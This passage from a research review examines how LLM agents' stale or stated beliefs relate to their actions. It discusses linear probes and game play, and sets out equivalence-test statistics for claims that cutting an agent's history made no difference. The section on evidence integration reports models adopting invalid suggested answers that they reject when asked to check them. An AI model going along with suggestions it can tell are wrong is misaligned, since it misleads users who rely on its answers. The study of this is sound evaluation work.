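| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The models also attempted more moves when they had the table, so the total number of violations didn't clearly fall. Restating the evidence to a model that acts without reasoning may correct its belief but leave much of the problem unsolved.

In another test, as in the debugging example, the agent's own note went out of date. The note correctly said whether a file was locked, and then a message announced that the lock had changed. The researchers measured responsiveness by comparing what the agent did with and without that message. Responsiveness rose from 7 points without reasoning to 33 with it for Qwen3-8B, and from 11 to 31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

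The old notes could do harm even in runs of at most eight turns. When a file had just become locked, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases with the notes in its history and in 10 of 75 without them. Allowing the model to reason reduced the errors with notes, but it still moved the file in 21 of 75 cases.

### Knowing the opponent and playing badly

In games, researchers can measure how much a correct belief would have helped. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares three open models' statements about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, with what linear probes could decode from the models' internal activity. A linear probe is a simple formula trained to predict a fact from the numbers a model computes while processing its input.

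The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in a word game, where the researchers couldn't train a probe in the usual way and used a cruder method. So an agent that states a wrong belief may still contain the information needed for a better one.

The researchers then calculated the best move given each decoded belief about the opponent's strategy in a repeated two-choice game. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more, so part of the failure was that the models did not act on what they believed.

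A preference for the letter A was partly responsible. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best move a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. An experimenter who offers the debugging agent a list of next steps should therefore shuffle the order and labels. Otherwise, a bias toward the first option could be mistaken for a failure to act on the evidence.

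The models had to reply with a single letter, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in an agent that reasons. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap nearly closed in games with two choices but reappeared with three.

### Adopting an answer that the model can reject

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, report an even larger gap between what models can judge and what they do. They gave twelve models logic puzzles whose solution is a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. In one trial, the model had to check a proposed solution. In another, it had to solve the same puzzle after a user or tool had suggested that solution.

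When the models could write out their working, eleven of them rejected 90% to 100% of the invalid solutions, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. Yet when the models were given the same solutions as suggestions, they adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted them all.

The models' verdicts on the answers came from a separate prompt that asked for a check. They show that the models could detect the error when asked, but not that they had detected it when they adopted the answer. The test therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that models adopted answers after "internally verifying their invalidity". The researchers also gave this checking prompt only invalid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A separate test on individual conditions included both valid and invalid cases, and its results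 suggest that most of the models could tell them apart. Some models may also have adopted an invalid answer because they couldn't find a better one. Ministral 3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles on its own.

The models may not have checked the suggestions. In related physics and biology tasks, they could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33. Gemma 4 31B, which wrote more, adopted 45% of the wrong suggestions in the third of trials where it wrote the least working and 21% in the third where it wrote the most. When it had to answer briefly, it adopted 93%. This pattern might be partly due to easier problems, but it suggests that the failure often comes at the second step, before the model has noticed any conflict. The debugging agent might likewise answer a consistency question correctly on one copy but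 never consider consistency on the copy that acts.

A model's answer about what it believed can also depend on when it is asked. Kawada and Kellis asked Llama 3.1 8B about 60 suggested answers to arithmetic problems. Before solving the problems, it called 58 of the suggestions correct. Afterwards, it had used 28 of them and called 29 correct. When the researchers altered its internal activity so that it used none, it still called 58 correct beforehand but called all 60 incorrect afterwards. If the debugging agent is asked about its diagnosis only after it has made the edit, it could therefore give an explanation that fits the edit, whatever it believed before.

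### What internal activity adds

Researchers can probe a model's internal activity to measure its belief at the moment it acts. Because this adds no question to the input, it avoids the risk that asking about the belief will prompt the model to revise it. However, probing requires access to that internal activity, which companies usually don't provide for their commercial models.

A probe shows that information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it. The input at turn 41 lists the loaded files, so a short program could work out from it that the service doesn't load the configuration file, whatever the agent believes. A probe can similarly pick up a trace of the input that the model doesn't use.

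This possibility affects the 95% figure for games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that a linear predictor trained directly on the game's history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the internal probe did, so the probe may have been recovering little more than a tally of the opponent's moves. The same kind of predictor did no better than chance on harder facts, such as which type of opponent the model faced, so the probes for those facts must have picked up something the model had computed.

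Researchers can test whether a model uses the decoded information by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Kawada and Kellis did this with wrong answers to arithmetic problems, some of which had the correct last digit. Checking that digit is a quick way to reject many wrong answers. A probe could distinguish wrong answers with the correct last digit from those without it, scoring 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 in Gemma 4 E4B, compared with about 0.47 with shuffled labels.

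They then pushed each model's internal activity along the direction that distinguished the two kinds of answer. Between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other, Gemma's acceptance of suggested answers rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's hardly changed. The information was at least as easy to decode in Llama, but changing it affected the answer only in Gemma.

A result like Llama's doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information, because the model may also hold it in a form that the probe didn't detect. The experiments that blocked attention to an earlier answer after a retraction had a similar weakness, because the information could have travelled by another route.

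Mouseli and Moayedi found that a model's answer to a question about a lock and the action it took depended on different parts of the input. They copied internal activity from a run with one history into a run with another. Copying it at the words of the question affected the answer most, while copying it at the earlier history had more effect on the action. The debugging agent's answer to "How likely is it that the configuration file is causing the fault?" may therefore not reflect the belief that guides its next edit. If the experimenter replaces the agent's reasoning just before turn 41 with reasoning that rejects the diagnosis, and the edit disappears, that is better evidence of what caused the edit than any answer the agent gives.

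## When can one say that cutting the history made no difference?

Researchers who report that a long history didn't cause a failure have usually cut the history and seen no clear improvement. Suppose an experimenter collects 40 decisions like the one at turn 41 and has the agent make each one twice, once with the full history and once with the last three turns. The agent gives a supported answer to 12 of them with the full history and 14 with the short one. The outcome differs in 8 of the 40 pairs, and the agent does better with the short history in 5 of those and worse in 3. If the cut had no effect on average, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 73% of the time, so the improvement is not statistically significant.

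But the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 17. Even if the cut raised the rate of supported answers by 10 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* against reporting such findings as "no difference". A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful effect, or that the study was too small to find one.

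### Ruling out effects that matter

An equivalence test can show that any effect of cutting the history is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that the effect is exactly zero. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin, such as 5 points in either direction. If the test rejects both a gain and a loss of 5 points or more, the full and cut histories are equivalent within that margin. With a 5% risk of error for each rejection, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the margin.

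An experimenter who also runs an ordinary significance test can get four kinds of result, as Lakens points out in *Equivalence Tests* (2017):

| 90% interval for the gain from cutting, in points | Reading with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | No significant difference, and any effect is smaller than the margin |
| +1 to +4 | The cut helps, but by less than the margin |
| +2 to +14 | The cut helps, perhaps by more than the margin |
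| −7 to +17 | Undecided |

The 40 decisions fall in the last row.

### How many decisions it takes

For paired yes-or-no outcomes, Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*, give this variance:

variance of the difference = (share of pairs that differ − difference²) ÷ number of pairs

If 20% of pairs differ and the true effect is zero, the 90% interval for 40 pairs extends 1.645 × √(0.20 ÷ 40), or about 12 percentage points, to either side. So even a measured difference of zero couldn't establish equivalence within 5 points.

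Lakens's sample-size formula, applied to the same case, becomes:

number of pairs = (1.645 + *z*)² × 0.20 ÷ margin²

Here *z* is 1.282 for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence (80% power) and 1.645 for a 90% chance. These are the results, rounded up to the next ten:

| Margin | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 60 |
| 10 points | 180 | 220 |
| 5 points | 690 | 870 |
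| 2 points | 4,290 | 5,420 |

These figures assume that the pairs are independent and that the estimated difference follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The normal approximation is rough when few pairs differ. For the 40 pairs, a more careful method that Hengelbrock and colleagues describe gives nearly 13 points instead of 12. The formula also assumes that the true effect is exactly zero. If it were 2 points, establishing equivalence within 5 points would take about twice as many pairs.

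A test of responsiveness also needs more decisions. The crowding estimate, R(short) − R(full), is the difference between the cut's effect when the evidence is present and its effect when the evidence is absent. If the two effects vary equally and independently, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,370 decisions for 80% power, and each decision requires four answers.

An experimenter who only wants to rule out an improvement can test one side of the margin, which takes about 500 pairs instead of 690. But a cut that made the agent 20 points worse would also pass this test, and a loss that large could mask some relief from crowding.

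### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on what the experimenter wants to claim. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If the pH would have to fall by about 0.3 units to explain the weakness, showing that it changed by less than 0.1 is enough to argue that acidity isn't a sufficient explanation.

The same reasoning applies to the invented figures for the debugging agent. Responsiveness was 25 points with the full history and 85 in the fresh prompt, a gap of 60. Establishing equivalence within 20 points would show that removing the old turns closes less than a third of the gap, and would take only about 90 decisions. A fairly small study can therefore show that the net effect of the old turns is not the main problem, but it can't show that the effect is negligible.

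*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), a study of language models that pass one another their internal working state, set its margin at 2.8 points, the average gain previously claimed for the method. On one set of medical questions, the interval ran from −1.3 to +2.1, which is inside the margin but doesn't exclude the 0.3-point gain claimed for those questions in particular.

If there is no other basis for choosing a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that one can test reliably with the available sample. With 40 pairs, the margin would be about 21 points, which at least shows how weak the study is.

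Choosing a margin after seeing the results defeats much of its purpose, because a researcher can then pick one wide enough to pass. *MOON*, the navigation study, set its margins this way, allowing 5 points for its four models together and 8 for each model separately. The pooled differences were less than a point, so the conclusion may well be right. But readers can't know whether the pooled margin would still have been 5 if an interval had reached 6.

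Other studies set no margin for the interval. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, labelled an effect "neutral" if it was smaller than 5 points, regardless of its interval. When Arjmandi cut graph problems to a quarter of their length but kept the relevant connections, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from −10.1 to 0. This counts as neutral under the rule, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable loss.

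A Bayesian version of the test uses a "region of practical equivalence" instead of the margin. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used one to check whether ending an evaluation early changed the scores. Three comparisons were undecided, which the paper correctly treats as too little evidence rather than as a difference.

### What an average can hide

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) reports that a selection of about 5% of a user's conversation history was "on par" with all of it. The models chose which of four responses best suited the user. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 54.4% of the 180 questions with either history, and GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 40.6% with the selection and 43.3% with the full history. The paper states that no equivalence margin was fixed in advance and that each condition was run once. If GPT-5.6 Terra was right with one history and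 wrong with the other on 20% of the questions, the 90% interval for the effect of the cut on its accuracy would run from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 3.

The long history could have hurt performance even if cutting it had left the scores exactly the same. Both models scored 15.6 points higher when they saw only the passage that revealed the relevant preference than when they saw the full history. The 5% selection contained part of that passage for only 61% of the questions, so lost evidence may have cancelled the benefit of a shorter input.

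The average also hid a loss on the 30 questions closest to belief revision, in which the user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. Both models scored 16.7 points lower on these questions with the selection than with the full history, because a selection could keep the preference and drop the request to forget it. On the other 150 questions, the selection did at least as well as the full history.

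Tasks that are too hard or too easy can also make an effect look smaller than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Suppose a shorter history raised success by 15 points on those 35 tasks and changed nothing elsewhere. The overall gain would be about 4 points, inside a 5-point margin. The tasks with fixed outcomes would also narrow the interval, making the study look more precise.

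Lencevicius's result fell within the 5-point margin he had registered in advance, but the tasks were so easy that an effect had almost no room to appear. GPT-6 Luna answered 399 of 400 questions correctly at the end of a multi-turn conversation and all 400 when the same material came in one message. He notes that this puts a limit on how much accuracy the multi-turn format loses on these easy tasks, but not on harder ones.

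### Points or odds

The choice between points and odds can also decide whether the cut appears to make no difference. Suppose an experiment gives these rates of supported answers:

| | Full history | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Without the evidence | 10% | 20% |
| With the evidence | 50% | 60% |

The cut adds 10 percentage points in both rows, so responsiveness is 40 points with either history and the crowding estimate is zero. The result is different in log-odds, the scale that many statistical models use for yes-or-no outcomes. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of a supported answer by 2.25, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which adds 0.41. On this scale, the evidence has less effect after the cut, multiplying the odds by 6 instead of 9.

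Lencevicius had this problem when he compared the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses in published runs of 25 games. The Standard harness cleared 83% of the early levels it reached and 58% of the late ones, while the Provider Adapter cleared 94% and 84%. The Adapter's lead grew from 11 to 26 percentage points, but its odds of clearing a level rose only from 3.2 to 3.9 times the Standard harness's odds. In his statistical model, the lead's growth was clear in percentage points but indistinguishable from zero in log-odds.

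Percentage points suit counting how many failures a repair would prevent, and odds suit comparing updates with Bayes' rule. An experimenter should choose the scale together with the margin, since a 5-point change alters the odds by a larger factor at 10% than at 50%.

### Repeated runs of the same tasks

A single run per task is weak evidence that cutting the history made a difference, or that it made none. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which of several runs with the same setup they used. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words.

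Repeating runs helps most when the pairs differ only by chance. If the 20% of differing pairs come entirely from random variation, running each task four times with each history reduces the number of tasks needed from about 690 to about 170. If half the variance comes from real differences between tasks, because cutting the history helps on some and hurts on others, the test still needs about 430. Small effects take many runs to detect in either case. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation for 500 software tasks in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per task and a 1-point gain about 36.

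Treating ten runs of one task as if they were ten independent tasks usually makes the interval too narrow, which can produce false equivalence as easily as a false difference. The usual remedy is to resample by task. The experimenter draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn task together, and recalculates the effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the results gives the interval. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends resampling by task for coding problems.

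Treating every turn as independent can cause many false alarms, because turns from the same user resemble one another. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) randomly divided an agent's users into two groups, with no real difference between them. A test that assumed independence raised at least one false alarm in 98% of such divisions.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) shows that the result of an equivalence test can depend on whether one resamples runs or tasks. The study set a 10-point margin in advance and had 90 paired runs, but these covered only 15 tasks. Resampling runs gave an interval of −8.9 to +8.9 points, which would pass, while resampling tasks gave −8.9 to +10.0, which reaches the margin. Two versions of the same configuration gave differences of −13.3 and +13.3 points. The paper concludes that 15 tasks are too few to determine equivalence.

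### Starting from failures

Experimenters often begin with failed runs, because those need explaining. Suppose an agent gives the supported answer 30% of the time whether its history is full or cut. If the experimenter takes 100 failed runs and retries them with the history cut, about 30 will succeed. About 30 would also have succeeded on a retry with the full history, so the 30-point improvement does not come from the cut. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases chosen for an unusually bad result tend to do better next time.

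Real agents recover often enough for this to matter. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 30 failed runs. Simply continuing from an earlier point had an estimated success rate of 26%, and starting over succeeded 39% of the time.

Comparing an intervention with a plain rerun can reverse a conclusion. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) gave robot-control models a corrective instruction after they had failed. Among 684 failures by publicly available models, 10.8% became successes with the correction and 20.9% did so on a plain retry with the same random seed. Without the retry, the correction would have appeared to help modestly. *ReplayRCA* (2026) builds this comparison into its method by replaying the agent's original action as a placebo and subtracting its success rate.

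Testing an intervention only on failed runs can mislead even when chance plays no part, because it leaves out the runs that the intervention would cause to fail. In *MOON*, the simulator was deterministic and the models always chose their top-ranked action. Clearing the history just after a wrong turn led to success in 195 of 790 runs that would have failed, a gain of 25 points. It also caused failure in 58 of 125 runs that would have succeeded, so the gain over all 915 runs was 15 points.

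Individual questions show the same effect. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared models question by question and found that questions with low initial accuracy mostly improved, while those with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Accuracy near 0% has almost no room to fall. An experimenter should therefore choose which decisions to test by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as taking every turn that follows direct contrary evidence, and then do new runs with both histories.

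### What to report

Readers need at least the following to judge a claim that cutting the history made no difference:

- The number of turns kept, *k*, and the number of tokens in both histories.
- The position of the evidence, and how often it survived the cut. When Arjmandi removed the middle of long texts and kept a quarter of their length, the necessary facts survived in fewer than 1% of cases on one test, and scores fell by 14 to 61 points. When Arjmandi cut only irrelevant text, no model's average score on that test fell.
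- The exact model version and settings. Arjmandi recorded the temperature used for each call, because two of the four models rejected the requested setting of 0.
- The harness and its version, including any limit at which it shortens the history by itself.
- Exclusions, refusals, crashes and reruns, with the rule for scoring each. In PersistGym-lite, two refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5 were enough to make the full history look one point worse than the short one.
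- Success rates with the evidence alone and with no evidence, to show that the task is solvable with the evidence and not without it. In an earlier version of Hayashi and Shin's experiment, models answered about half the questions correctly without seeing any conversation, when guessing would have given 25%.
- The margin, the scale, the number of tasks, the runs per task and the unit of resampling, with the date of any change made after results came in.

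If the agent continues from a restored state, the report should also show how closely an unedited continuation matched the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that several existing methods edit and rerun agents this way, but they found no such measurement reported for any of them.
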